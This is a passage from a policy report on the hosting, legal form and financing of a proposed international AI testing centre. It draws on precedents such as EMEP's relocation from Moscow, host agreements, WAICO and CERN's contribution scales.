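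Having several centres protects members less than it might seem to, because EMEP's centres divide the work. When the Moscow centre had the mandate to model heavy metals, no other centre did. The measuring centre in Norway could show that a result from Moscow was inaccurate but could not replace it. Duplicate modelling happens mostly in research projects. *EMEP MSC-East activities* (Travnikov, Garcia Arevalo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses several models to estimate how mercury pollution varies and where it comes from. If separately built models agree, a state has less reason to blame one centre's choices, but the models can all be wrong if they use the same emissions data.

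### The 1984 financing protocol

EMEP was first funded by the United Nations Environment Programme, whose support ran until the end of 1984, and by voluntary payments from governments. The preamble to EMEP's financing protocol, reproduced in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1988), states that these sources together had been "inadequate to support fully the EMEP work plan". Governments therefore signed the protocol, a separate treaty to pay for the international centres, in September 1984. It entered into force in January 1988.

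The protocol makes contributions mandatory for parties in the area EMEP covers. A table annexed to the treaty lists their percentage shares, which members have since revised broadly in line with the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. Party $i$, with a share $s_i$, owes $s_iB$ towards an approved budget $B$. A country with a 2 per cent share would owe \$40,000 towards a budget of \$2 million, even if it disliked that year's results.

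Governments can pay in kind, which helps those that have scientists but little foreign currency. In 2003 only Belarus paid this way, according to UNECE (2004). Canada and the United States lie outside the area that EMEP covers and pay voluntarily, though Environment and Climate Change Canada (2018) acknowledges that the other members expect Canada to contribute from time to time.

Several members have paid late or not at all. UNECE (2009) listed Romania as owing for three years, Malta for two, and Montenegro and Serbia for one. Ukraine still owed \$316,194 for nine years between 1992 and 2001, which it was to settle through two projects. In 2007 it had told the Executive Body that it had secured financing for them. Under the protocol, the centres can keep claiming unpaid contributions for years, but they cannot use the money for salaries until it arrives.

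Administrative delays can also hold up funding. In 2022 the members had a duty to pay and many were apparently willing, but the secretariat sent out its payment requests late. The EU complained of "significant harm" to all the convention's centres, which depend on predictable payments.

Much of the air convention's work has no mandatory funding. Governments pay for their own monitoring stations. TFEIP (2024) notes that, as a task force, it receives no money from the convention and relies on voluntary contributions, even for tasks that support the revision of the Gothenburg Protocol. UNECE (2006) compared several environmental treaties, giving the EMEP protocol as its example of mandatory funding and listing the convention's other activities among those with a voluntary fund.

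The Coordination Centre for Effects, which maps critical loads, was funded voluntarily. It was based at the Dutch public health institute RIVM and depended on Dutch money. According to slides on the TFEIP site, the Netherlands decided to withdraw that budget in 2018, when the convention's work plan already exceeded the available funds. Representatives of ten countries and the European Commission met to discuss what to do, and the German Environment Agency later took over the centre. The convention was fortunate that another rich member had the right expertise, that the notice was fairly long, and that the dispute was about money rather than trust in the host.

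### The Moscow centre after 2022

The Moscow centre, MSC-East, kept working for a time after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The *Final Agenda* (2022) for an early May meeting of the task force on measurements and modelling (TFMM) lists Ilia Ilyin of MSC-East as presenting new work on heavy metals and organic pollutants, after the two Norwegian centres.

The dispute escalated in December 2022, when Ukraine objected at the Executive Body's session to including money for MSC-East in the 2023 budget. The EU and its members supported Ukraine and agreed on the need to reconsider where the centre was located and how it worked "in the current circumstances". They backed a proposal for the Steering Body to assess the options for moving it and report within a year.

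The EU's complaint was about the Moscow centre's host state, and nothing in its statement suggests that the centre had falsified or distorted its results. For Ukraine, contributing to the programme now partly meant contributing to an institution in the country that was attacking it, and no review of the heavy metals model could have answered that objection. At the same session, Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova left a regional coordinating group that Russia had led, according to Belousova's *Ukraine managed to eliminate the international climate group*.

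The funding record is incomplete. The EU's statements do not give the final budget for 2023, so they do not show whether Moscow received anything that year. Interfax's *Russia decides not to pay fee to UN Economic Commission for Europe* (2023) reports that the Russian government decided in January 2023 not to pay an annual fee to UNECE for 2022. The report does not mention EMEP, and the fee may have been unrelated to the programme's mandatory contributions.

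The Steering Body reviewed the options in September 2023. In December the Executive Body designated the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana as the new host from 1 January 2024, according to UNECE slides. The change came almost two years after the invasion, but only about a year after Ukraine's objection. The Basel Convention needed at least two years to replace its centre in El Salvador. One reason for the difference is that the air convention's members meet every year, so they could ask for a study at one session and choose a host at the next.

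The members had also wanted to keep a centre in the east of the region. In 2022 the EU said it would welcome offers from Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia to take over MSC-East's work in the medium or long term. Georgia and Ukraine offered to host a centre, but by then the EU was supporting a different kind of body for the region, which would help national experts work with the EMEP centres. The EU asked for a roadmap towards such a body. The modelling went to an EU member state. That was probably the safe choice for continuity, but it left all five centres in Norway, Austria and Slovenia.

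The new host needed time to set up a working centre after it was designated. In 2024 its team was still arranging computing time and installing its modelling system, GLEMOS, according to *EMEP MSC-E activities* (Travnikov, Gačnik and colleagues, 2024). The Moscow centre had developed GLEMOS, and Oleg Travnikov, who leads the new team, had worked on it there. The members could transfer the centre's title by a vote, but they could not order a scientist to move or a Russian institute to hand over its computers, so the transfer depended a good deal on having someone in Ljubljana who knew the model.

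By October 2025 the centre was again producing the programme's main report on its pollutants. Travnikov led the report, *Transboundary pollution by heavy metals and POPs* (Travnikov, Garcia Arevalo and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from the emissions and measurement centres. In 2026 the team was also studying heavy metals and organic pollutants at sea, the sources of pollution in the Arctic, and dioxins from wildfires.

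Russia responded by leaving the financing protocol. It deposited its withdrawal on 23 July 2024, effective 21 October, according to the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2024). TASS's *Russia withdrawing from Protocol to Transboundary Air Pollution Convention* presents the withdrawal as a response to the relocation, which it says Ukraine initiated and all European delegations supported. Russia no longer has to contribute to EMEP's budget but remains a party to the convention.

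The members therefore kept the function but had one fewer contributor to pay for it. They may also find it harder to get good data from Russia, and the modellers need its emissions figures to calculate how much pollution crosses its borders in either direction. A pooled AI centre would face a worse version of this problem if its host were also home to a large developer, because an offended host could withdraw access to the models as well as its funding.

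### Two kinds of centre in the Mediterranean

A centre is easier to move if the host does not employ its staff. Mediterranean states have tried both arrangements at the same time under the Barcelona Convention, their treaty to protect the sea from pollution.

REMPEC, the Regional Marine Pollution Emergency Response Centre for the Mediterranean Sea, has worked from Malta since 1976. It helps coastal states prevent pollution from ships and prepare for oil and chemical spills. When a spill happens, it can advise the affected state and help it find experts and equipment. It has no fleet, so governments and contractors supply the ships and crews. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, administers the centre and employs its staff, and the members of the Barcelona Convention help pay for it through a common trust fund.

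Most of the other Mediterranean centres are national institutions with a regional role. The Tunis centre for protected areas is a Tunisian public body, and the Split centre for coastal planning is a Croatian institution. Plan Bleu, which studies the region's environment and economy, is an association under French law. The Barcelona centre for sustainable consumption and production developed within the Catalan waste agency, and a national environmental institute in Rome hosts the information centre.

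A national institution usually employs its director and staff under the host country's law, and the host government may have a say in who is hired. A change of government or a cut in the parent agency's budget can disrupt the regional work, even unintentionally. In return, the members get offices, experienced colleagues and often national money. The institution can also offer scientific depth that a small international secretariat would struggle to build.

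REMPEC's staff answer to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which is based outside Malta. If Malta became an unsuitable host, the IMO could in principle move the posts, files and contracts elsewhere without asking a Maltese ministry to release its employees. EMEP's members could not do this with their centre in Moscow. But being run by a UN agency also subjects REMPEC to the agency's recruitment rules, salary scales and overheads, which an office of this size cannot easily sustain for long if the trust fund runs short.

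The two arrangements suit different work. Research and training can survive a gap between hosts, but a state with oil coming ashore needs help that day, which is a good reason for an international organisation to employ the emergency centre's staff. At an AI testing centre, this would help only with staffing, because the computers and any secure rooms built for them would still be in the host state.

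## Choosing a host and limiting its influence

The state that hosts a testing centre can delay visas, cut support or hear about results early. The founders can limit this influence through the centre's legal form and the host agreement, which is the contract with the host state on premises, immunities, taxes, entry of staff and departure.

### Legal forms open to the founders

Founders could create a new organisation by treaty, set up a unit inside an existing one, sign a memorandum among themselves, or give a mandate to a national body. The times below are rough because a political dispute can delay any of these options.

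| Legal form | Time to found | Contracts and secrets | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Usually years, because parliaments have to ratify | It signs contracts and holds secrets in its own name | The members together; a single state can only leave |
| Unit inside an existing organisation | Months to a few years, depending on when the parent's members meet | The parent signs, and its secrecy rules apply | The parent's governing body |
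| Memorandum among states | Months to a few years of negotiation | In its own name only if a law or another treaty allows it | The participants, or in practice a host that pulls out |
| National body with a mandate | Shortest, since the body exists already | It signs and holds secrets under the host's law | The host; the members can only withdraw the mandate |

A testing centre needs legal personality to own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A developer that hands over an unreleased model will want an enforceable confidentiality agreement. If the centre has no legal personality, a ministry or institute of the host state will probably have to sign that agreement. The host government would then hold the developer's secrets, subject to its own courts and freedom-of-information law, and the other members would have to ask it for access.

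A treaty organisation avoids this problem but takes longest to set up. European states signed the convention for ECMWF, their shared weather forecasting centre, in October 1973. It entered into force in November 1975, and the centre began regular forecasts in 1979. Founders can shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally, before their parliaments ratify it, or by letting it enter into force after very few ratifications. But under either shortcut, a state that has not ratified can usually leave more easily, and its courts may not recognise the body's immunities.

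An existing organisation already has immunities, a payroll and auditors, so a testing unit inside it can start sooner. But every member of the parent organisation would have a say in the unit, including any that oppose testing, and a UN agency can have more than 150 members. Developers would understandably be nervous about giving the unit their secrets.

A national body is the easiest to start and the easiest for the host to stop, as El Salvador did with its Basel centre.

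The founders could start with a memorandum and negotiate a treaty while the centre's staff learn to do the work. But they may lose interest in the treaty once the centre is running.

### NATO's centres of excellence

NATO's centres of excellence show how much states can do together under a memorandum. Each of these small bodies trains people, writes doctrine and does research on one military subject, such as cyber defence or cold-weather operations. They are outside NATO's command structure, and NATO does not pay for them.

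One country, the framework nation, offers to host a centre and usually provides the building and core staff. Others join as sponsoring nations by signing a memorandum on the budget, the posts and a steering committee on which each has a seat. They share the running costs and send staff, whose salaries they continue to pay. A second memorandum, with NATO's transformation command, covers what the centre will do for the alliance. NATO then accredits the centre if it meets NATO's criteria. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, can also make the centre an international military organisation under the Paris Protocol of 1952, which gives it legal personality.

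Estonia proposed the cyber defence centre in Tallinn in 2004. Seven countries signed its memorandum in May 2008, and NATO accredited it that October. Accreditation was quick partly because NATO's members had settled the legal questions in the Paris Protocol half a century earlier. The founders of an AI centre could not rely on such a treaty, so the host would probably have to pass a law for the centre. Finland did this for a centre on hybrid threats in Helsinki, which is not one of NATO's accredited centres. Nine states signed the memorandum in April 2017, the Finnish parliament gave the centre legal capacity, and it opened that autumn. A later parliament could amend that law without the other participants' consent, though doing so would offend them.

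A sponsoring nation that is unhappy with a centre can leave it, but if the framework nation leaves, the others lose the building and probably the director. The Tallinn centre's directors have all been Estonian, which does not seem to have put countries off, since more than 30 now take part. This may be because the centre has little power over them. Its best-known product, the *Tallinn Manual*, is a study by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, and governments can ignore it. Countries would probably care more about the nationality of a director whose staff could delay the release of a valuable AI model.

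### What a host agreement has to settle

The United Nations' 1947 agreement with the United States on its New York headquarters contains most of the clauses usually found in such agreements. An AI testing centre would need nearly all of them, with some changes to cover computers.

**Premises.** The agreement should identify the buildings, who owns them and who pays for repairs. Even if the host provides free offices, the agreement should set out what happens to them if the centre leaves. When the European Medicines Agency moved from London to Amsterdam in 2019 because of Brexit, its London lease ran until 2039 and had no break clause. The High Court in London ruled that Brexit had not ended the lease, so the agency had to find a subtenant.

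**Archives and servers.** Inviolability means that the host's officials may not enter, search or seize without the centre's consent. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities protects all documents "belonging to it or held by it", wherever they are. That would arguably cover a developer's model on the centre's own machines, but a new agreement should name servers, backups and encryption keys explicitly. Estonia made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of government data there in a "data embassy", protected like a diplomatic mission. If the centre rents computing from a cloud company, the host or another state could still serve an order on that company.

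Inviolability also does not prevent eavesdropping. To make a stolen disk useless, the members could split its encryption key into, say, five shares held in five countries, with any three shares needed to unlock the disk. The host could not open a stored model alone. Splitting the key protects a running model less well, because the machine needs a readable copy in memory.

The centre should be immune from lawsuits, and its staff should be immune for their official acts. The director should have to waive staff immunity where it would obstruct justice. Hosts often give their own nationals narrower protection, out of a reasonable concern that citizens could escape ordinary law, but this may make a locally recruited engineer easier to pressure than a foreign colleague.

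**Visas.** The host should promise to admit staff, visiting experts and members' delegates promptly, whatever its relations with their governments. An AI centre should ask the host to issue visas within a fixed number of days, since a model may be available for testing for only a few weeks before release.

The centre normally pays no direct taxes and no customs duties on official purchases, and its foreign staff pay no host income tax on their salaries. For an AI centre, the exemption for imported processors could be worth more than all the others combined. The agreement should also let the centre take its equipment out of the country. If another state's export rules cover the processors, the centre will also need that state's permission, which the host cannot promise.

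**Security and electricity.** The host's police usually protect the outside of the site, and the organisation controls the inside. Under the New York agreement, if public services fail, American authorities must treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies. An AI centre would want the same clause. It would also want a guaranteed grid connection, because the clause covers only emergencies and the local network may not be able to supply enough power on a normal day.

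**Liability.** Hosts commonly insist that they bear no international responsibility for what an organisation does on their territory, so if someone steals a model from the centre, the developer will seek compensation from the members. The members should agree beforehand who pays and up to what amount, and buy insurance if it is available.

**Disputes.** The UN's headquarters agreement with the United States sends unresolved disputes to three arbitrators, but it gives the UN no way to compel the host to take part. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN. The UN asked for arbitration and the US government declined. The International Court of Justice advised in April 1988 that the US had to arbitrate, but the dispute ended that June when an American judge ruled that the law did not apply to the mission.

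Either the host country or the centre should be able to end the hosting agreement, and the centre's immunities should continue until it has removed its property. The notice period should be longer than the time needed to build a replacement, which could be several years for a large computing site.

### How a host gains influence

A host can keep every clause of the agreement and still have more influence than the other members.

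| Channel | What the host can do | Safeguard | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and courts | Pass laws or hear cases that affect the centre | Immunity in a treaty, with arbitration | The host's own judges interpret the immunity first |
| Visas | Keep out or delay particular people | A duty to admit them within a fixed time | Hosts usually claim an exception for national security |
| Premises and money | Offer extra support, then threaten to withdraw it | A written contribution and a cap on extra gifts | Members who will not pay more may need the gifts |
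| Local recruitment | Supply most of the engineers and support staff | Open competition and loans of staff from other members | Local people cost less and do not need to move |
| Security vetting | Reject candidates and collect personal details | Each member vets its own nationals, and the host accepts the result | A host that distrusts a member may withhold secrets |
| Informal proximity | Meet the director often and hear results early | A public log of meetings and release to all members at once | Nobody can log every dinner |

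Courts can weaken a protection that a centre has relied on for years. Indian fishermen and farmers sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's Washington-based arm for lending to companies, over a power plant it had helped to finance. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that American law gives international organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, so people can sue them over some commercial activities. Some organisations have broader immunity under their own treaties, which is a good reason to write a centre's immunity into its treaty rather than rely on the host's general law.

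The visa clause has an equally mixed record. The United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, in 1988, and the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva so that he could speak. In 2025 the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and other officials, and he addressed the Assembly by video. An evaluator who has to work in a secure room could not take part by video.

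Vetting is especially awkward for an AI centre. The centre would hold information on how to misuse dangerous models, so the host has a legitimate reason to check who enters. But the host can use the same power to exclude specialists from a state it dislikes, and secrecy rules may let it do so without giving a reason. If each member vets its own people instead, the centre's security depends on the member with the weakest vetting. One compromise is to require the host to present evidence to a small panel of members whenever it objects to a candidate, though intelligence services would probably resist sharing that evidence.

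Founders sometimes also give the host a formal privilege. An amendment to the General Regulations of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, gives the country that hosted the union's last Congress the right to chair its 41-member Council of Administration. The chair passes to another country when the Congress meets elsewhere, but at a centre with a permanent location, the same rule would give it to one state permanently.

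### The science centre that left Moscow

The International Science and Technology Center shows what members can preserve when a host leaves. The European Community, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to create it in November 1992. It paid weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union to do civilian research, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills elsewhere.

The Russian parliament did not ratify the agreement. The parties signed a protocol to apply it provisionally, which allowed the centre to open in Moscow in 1994 without waiting for ratification. The centre stayed there on that basis for about two decades and funded a large amount of research.

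In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal. The centre had time to finish projects in Russia while its remaining members arranged a new base in Kazakhstan, which had already joined. It moved its headquarters to Astana, and in December 2015 the parties signed an agreement to continue it. The members could keep the centre going because it was their joint body and no Russian institute owned it. EMEP's members lacked this advantage when they moved the Moscow air pollution centre, whose staff worked for a Russian host.

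The centre nevertheless lost much of its original purpose, because most of the scientists and laboratories it had supported were in Russia, and it had to turn to projects in other countries. An AI centre could lose access to the models it tests in the same way if large developers were based in its host country.

### The weather centre that added sites

ECMWF has expanded into new countries while staying in its first host country, the UK. Its headquarters in Reading did not have room for the next generation of supercomputers, so its members invited offers to host them. In 2017 they chose a former tobacco factory in Bologna, which the Italian authorities had offered to convert. The data centre opened in September 2021 and took over the daily forecasts in October 2022. ECMWF kept the old machines in Reading running while engineers tested the new ones, which meant paying for both for a time but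 avoided a gap in the forecasts.

The EU pays ECMWF to run climate and air quality services in Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. After Brexit, the EU wanted that work done inside the Union, so ECMWF's members held another competition and chose Bonn for the new office in December 2020. The UK remained a full member because ECMWF is not an EU body, and Reading kept the headquarters. Reading therefore lost some jobs because of a dispute between the host and a major funder, but the organisation did not split.

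ECMWF could put its computers in Bologna, away from most of its scientists, because they can send work there over a network. AI evaluators also use remote machines, though a developer may insist that some tests take place in a closed room next to the hardware. ECMWF's three sites, in the UK, Italy and Germany, mostly do different jobs, so Bonn could not simply take over if the Italian government closed the data centre. Italy now physically controls the most important equipment, while the UK hosts the headquarters. This spreads influence among the hosts, but also means more than one of them could interrupt the work.

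### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most recent AI organisation with a permanent host is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched on 16 July 2026. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai that day, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited by 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

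WAICO is not tasked with testing frontier models. In an article-by-article analysis of the WAICO agreement, the international law professor Magliveras (2026) lists the organisation's functions as matching supply and demand among members, building capacity, coordinating strategies and technical standards, supporting joint research and open-source work, promoting global governance, and cooperating with other organisations. The agreement covers only civilian AI. This mandate is weaker than the one proposed on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, which would give WAICO authority to harmonise safety standards. The agreement does show what a host with a large AI industry was prepared to sign.

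SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes WAICO's seat in Shanghai as permanent and pairs it with another new body, the World Data Organization in Beijing. WAICO nevertheless held its first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. This may have been for practical reasons, since the organisation was still setting itself up, but meeting in the capital also puts delegates close to the host's ministries.

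WAICO's members owe annual contributions on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The members may also take account of development and ability to pay. WAICO can earn money from projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals. The Council, where the members sit, must approve each gift, and the gift must not distort the organisation's purposes. This rule is sensible, but members who rely on a donor will find it hard to say that its money distorts those purposes.

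The host can also spend its own money outside the official budget. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a think tank on Asia, notes that little is known about WAICO's funding and that President Xi Jinping has promised Chinese AI training and seminars for developing countries. If China pays for these directly, it can choose the teachers and subjects without a vote in the Council.

WAICO's Council elects its chair with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and hosting gives China no right to the position. Magliveras notes that the agreement does not define the chair's powers. The head of the Secretariat may matter more, because that person will run the office day to day. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership in August.

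The voting rules are fairly even-handed, but they could favour the first members to join. The Council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum. It tries to decide by consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. With all 38 members, the smallest valid meeting is 26, and if everyone there votes, 18 can carry a decision. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and a Council of three could meet with two members. If both voted, both would have to agree. Magliveras says one member could carry a decision, which would be correct only if the other abstained. A very small group could therefore write the first financial rules and rules of procedure for everyone who joins later.

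China made sure to be in that group. Its legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry presents China as the first to do so. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* reports that Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China. China receives such notices as the depositary, the state that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so one of the two may be wrong.

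A member can leave after giving at least a year's notice and paying what it owes. This protects members' freedom more than their influence. SESEC notes that most of them have limited technical capability and asks whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. Both concerns are plausible. When one member has most of the engineers, models and training courses, an equal vote gives the others little influence.

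The choice of host also affects who joins. No G7 or EU country signed in July. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters, about Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Under the draft, members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Kazakhstan had joined both. The draft does not name China, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. It still suggests that a centre in either of the leading AI countries would face pressure from the other, and that a centre elsewhere might too.

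### One seat, a rotating seat or several sites

A permanent seat is the cheapest to run and the easiest to secure. Staff settle, the host invests, and developers need to inspect only one building. But a permanent seat also gives the host time to gain every kind of influence described above, and moving the centre becomes more expensive each year.

Rotation prevents this, and it can work for a small office, which has little to move. One option considered for the Tehran Convention (2012), the treaty to protect the Caspian Sea, was to move its secretariat to a different country every four years, with each host providing a standard package of support. A rich country could not then win the seat simply by offering better offices.

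A laboratory is much harder to move. A centre that moves every $T$ years, and runs the old and new sites together for $m$ years each time so that testing does not stop, pays for about $1 + m/T$ sites on average. With a move every four years and one year of overlap, it would cost a quarter more than a fixed laboratory, before construction and moving costs. ECMWF needed about five years from choosing Bologna to running its forecasts there. If an AI laboratory took as long, each new host in a four-year rotation would have to start work before the previous one had opened.

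With each move, the centre would also have to wipe every disk or guard it in transit, and developers might want to inspect the new rooms before allowing their models in. The new host would have to accept existing security clearances or vet staff again, which can take months. Some staff would resign rather than move their families every four years, and they would often be the experienced people AI companies most want to hire.

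Several permanent laboratories offer a better protection if they can do each other's work. Suppose the centre has $N$ equal sites and wants to keep its full capacity after losing any one of them. The remaining $N-1$ have to carry the whole load, so the total capacity it must buy is

$$\frac{N}{N-1}$$

times what it needs. For two sites that is twice the necessary capacity, and for three it is one and a half times. The extra machines would be useful in normal times for repeating tests. But three sites also mean three host agreements, three sets of local staff and three places where someone could steal a model. Some developers would probably allow their most sensitive systems into only one.

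Two laboratories in different countries, with a small secretariat in a third, would therefore be a reasonable starting point for a centre that can afford it. If one host obstructed the centre's work, the members could move urgent tests to the other laboratory within days and take the years they need to replace the first. They should be able to decide this without the host's vote. They should also be able to do so at a special meeting, because a host could do a lot of damage before the next annual meeting.

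## Paying for a centre without giving one payer control

Whoever pays for a centre can threaten to stop, and the threat is strongest when the centre cannot replace the money quickly. Founders can weaken the threat by spreading the cost among many payers, fixing their shares in advance and saving enough to keep the centre running if a payer leaves.

### What each kind of money buys

| Source of money | Who sets the amount | Influence it can buy | A possible limit |
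|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | The members, by formula | A large payer can threaten to leave or pay late | A ceiling, a reserve and a notice period |
| Voluntary contributions | Each donor | The donor can reduce them at any time | Pledges for several years |
| Earmarked contributions | Each donor | The donor chooses the subject | A cap on their part of the budget |
| Host contributions | The host, usually in its offer | The host can expect favours in return | A written commitment and an outside valuation |
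| Philanthropy | A foundation or rich individual | The donor can favour its own view of the risks | Published terms and a cap on each donor |
| Fees | The centre or its members | A developer can send fewer models | A legal duty to submit them, or a general levy |

Assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed formula, give a centre the steadiest income, although EMEP's mandatory payments still arrive late. The Basel and Stockholm centres depend mostly on hosts and donors, so they often have an approved plan before they have the money for it.

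An earmarked contribution is a voluntary payment that the centre may spend only on a purpose the donor names. It can change the centre's programme less than the donor expects. Suppose the members had planned to spend €5 million on cyber tests, and a donor then gives €5 million for the same tests. The centre can move its own money to biological tests, so the donor has in effect paid for those. Earmarking changes the programme when the gift is larger than the planned spending on that subject, or when the donor insists that its money be added to that spending. A centre funded mainly by such gifts has little money of its own to move, so its donors largely decide what it tests.

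A host can pay in cash or provide buildings, electricity and staff. Contributions in kind are easier for many governments to offer, but they are hard to value. For example, a host might count five-year-old processors at the price it paid for them. A centre also can't use a donated building to pay salaries. This may be why members of CERIC-ERIC, a consortium of Central European research facilities, agreed to allow annual cash contributions alongside those in kind, from 2024 at the earliest. The *Statutes of CERIC ERIC* (2024) also require the consortium's assembly to consider every five years whether the seat should stay in the same country, currently Italy, which gives the host a reason to keep its promises.

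Philanthropists can pay faster than governments, which would help a new centre through the years before its members' parliaments approve a budget. But some AI safety donors also have a financial interest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a well-known donor to the field, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Such a donor may have no wish to influence a test, but a rival company could still question the result. The centre could refuse gifts from anyone who owns a large stake in a company it tests, but it would then turn away some of its most likely donors.

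### How CERN divides its bill

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, divides its costs among 25 member states according to their national income. The members owe 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026. These are some of the shares that CERN lists:

| Member | Share of the total (%) | Contribution (million francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44 | 251.9 |
| United Kingdom | 15.07 | 185.7 |
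| France | 12.96 | 159.7 |
| Italy | 9.64 | 118.8 |
| Spain | 7.01 | 86.4 |
| Switzerland | 3.77 | 46.5 |
| Serbia | 0.32 | 3.9 |
| Estonia | 0.17 | 2.1 |

The four largest payers provide 58 per cent of the budget. Germany pays about 121 times as much as Estonia, but each has one vote in the Council. Many important decisions need the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 17 of the 25. The 17 that pay least provide 23 per cent of the budget, so in theory they could outvote the eight that pay the rest.

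Large payers have had more weight in CERN's Finance Committee, which recommends the scale of contributions, than in the Council, which approves it. In 2010, according to CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010), a recommendation needed the support of two-thirds of the members and of states providing at least 51 per cent of the money, while the Council's approval needed only two-thirds of the members. Under the committee's 2010 rule and the 2026 shares, Germany, the UK and France together would fall just short of blocking a recommendation and would need one more member.

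The same document shows how CERN worked out each share for 2011. It took each member's net national income, which is roughly what a country earns in a year after allowing for worn-out buildings and machines, for 2007, 2008 and 2009. It combined the three figures as

$$\hat{y} = -\tfrac{7}{6}\,y_{2007} + \tfrac{2}{6}\,y_{2008} + \tfrac{11}{6}\,y_{2009}.$$

The weights differ from those of an ordinary average because they project the figures forward. The result is the same as fitting a straight line to the three years and extending it to 2011, the year of the contribution. CERN then converted each result into Swiss francs at the average exchange rate for July to October 2010 and divided it by the total for all members.

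This method favours a country whose income has just fallen. Finland earned between €121 billion and €135 billion in each of the three years, but the line sloped down after the financial crisis, so CERN assessed it on €115 billion. Poland's income was growing, so CERN assessed it on more than it had ever earned. CERN has since revised its arrangements, and the current calculation may differ in detail. Shares still move with the economy. Germany's fell from 21.13 per cent in CERN's 2024 scale to 20.44 per cent two years later.

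CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) has several provisions that founders of an AI centre could copy. The Council can cap any member's percentage share of a programme's funding, and it can adjust the contribution of a member with a low income per person. A state that joins late must also pay towards the buildings and equipment that earlier members already paid for, which reduces what the others owe. Without this rule, a government could save money by letting others build the laboratory and joining once it worked.

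A share based on national income is also harder to dispute than one based on the size of each country's AI industry, because governments already publish income figures. An industry-based formula would make the countries with the largest developers pay the most, and those countries already have influence because they control access to models.

### Shares with a floor and a ceiling

A ceiling on each member's contribution limits how much the centre depends on its richest member, and a floor makes each member pay enough to take the centre seriously and to cover the centre's cost of dealing with that member. The United Nations caps each member's share of its regular budget at 22 per cent, and only the United States reaches that cap.

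If $y_i$ is the income of member $i$, $f$ the floor and $c$ the ceiling, its share is

$$s_i = \min\{c,\ \max\{f,\ k\,y_i\}\},$$

where the members choose the number $k$ so that all the shares add up to 100 per cent. In practice, an accountant first calculates each share from income alone. Members above the ceiling come down to it, members below the floor go up to it, and the rest divide what remains in proportion to their income. If this pushes another member over the ceiling, the accountant repeats the step. A ceiling of 22 per cent needs at least five members, because four could cover no more than 88 per cent of the budget.

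In this invented example, ten members share a budget of €100 million, with a ceiling of 22 per cent and a floor of 1 per cent on each member's share. Each contribution in millions of euros is therefore also a percentage of the budget. The last column shows what the others would owe if A left and they kept the same budget.

| Member | Share of joint income (%) | Contribution (€ million) | Contribution after A leaves (€ million) |
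|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.0 | 22.0 | – |
| B | 16.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 |
| C | 12.0 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| D | 10.0 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| E | 8.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| F | 6.0 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| G | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| H | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| I | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| J | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A would owe €38 million based on income alone. The ceiling cuts this by €16 million. The floor raises an extra €0.8 million from I and J, and B to H cover the remaining €15.2 million. Each of them pays a quarter more than it would based on income alone.

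The members between the limits pay more every year so that they lose €22 million, rather than €38 million, if A leaves. But the formula favours the richest member, since B pays more than twice as much as A per euro of income. Governments that consider this unfair could choose a higher ceiling, but they would then depend more on A.

### When the largest payer leaves

A's departure leaves a gap of €22 million a year. If the others fill it, B pays only 10 per cent more, because it then reaches the ceiling, while C to H each pay 35 per cent more. Some of their finance ministries would probably refuse, and the centre would then have to cut its work.

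A reserve of six months' spending, or €50 million, would cover the gap for about 27 months. If A also had to give a year's notice and kept paying during it, the centre would have a little over three years to find new members or reduce its costs. That would be long enough for staff contracts to run out and for the centre to renegotiate most leases. If A were also the host, that might not be long enough to build a new computing site, since ECMWF's move to Bologna took about five years. Moving would also use up the reserve faster.

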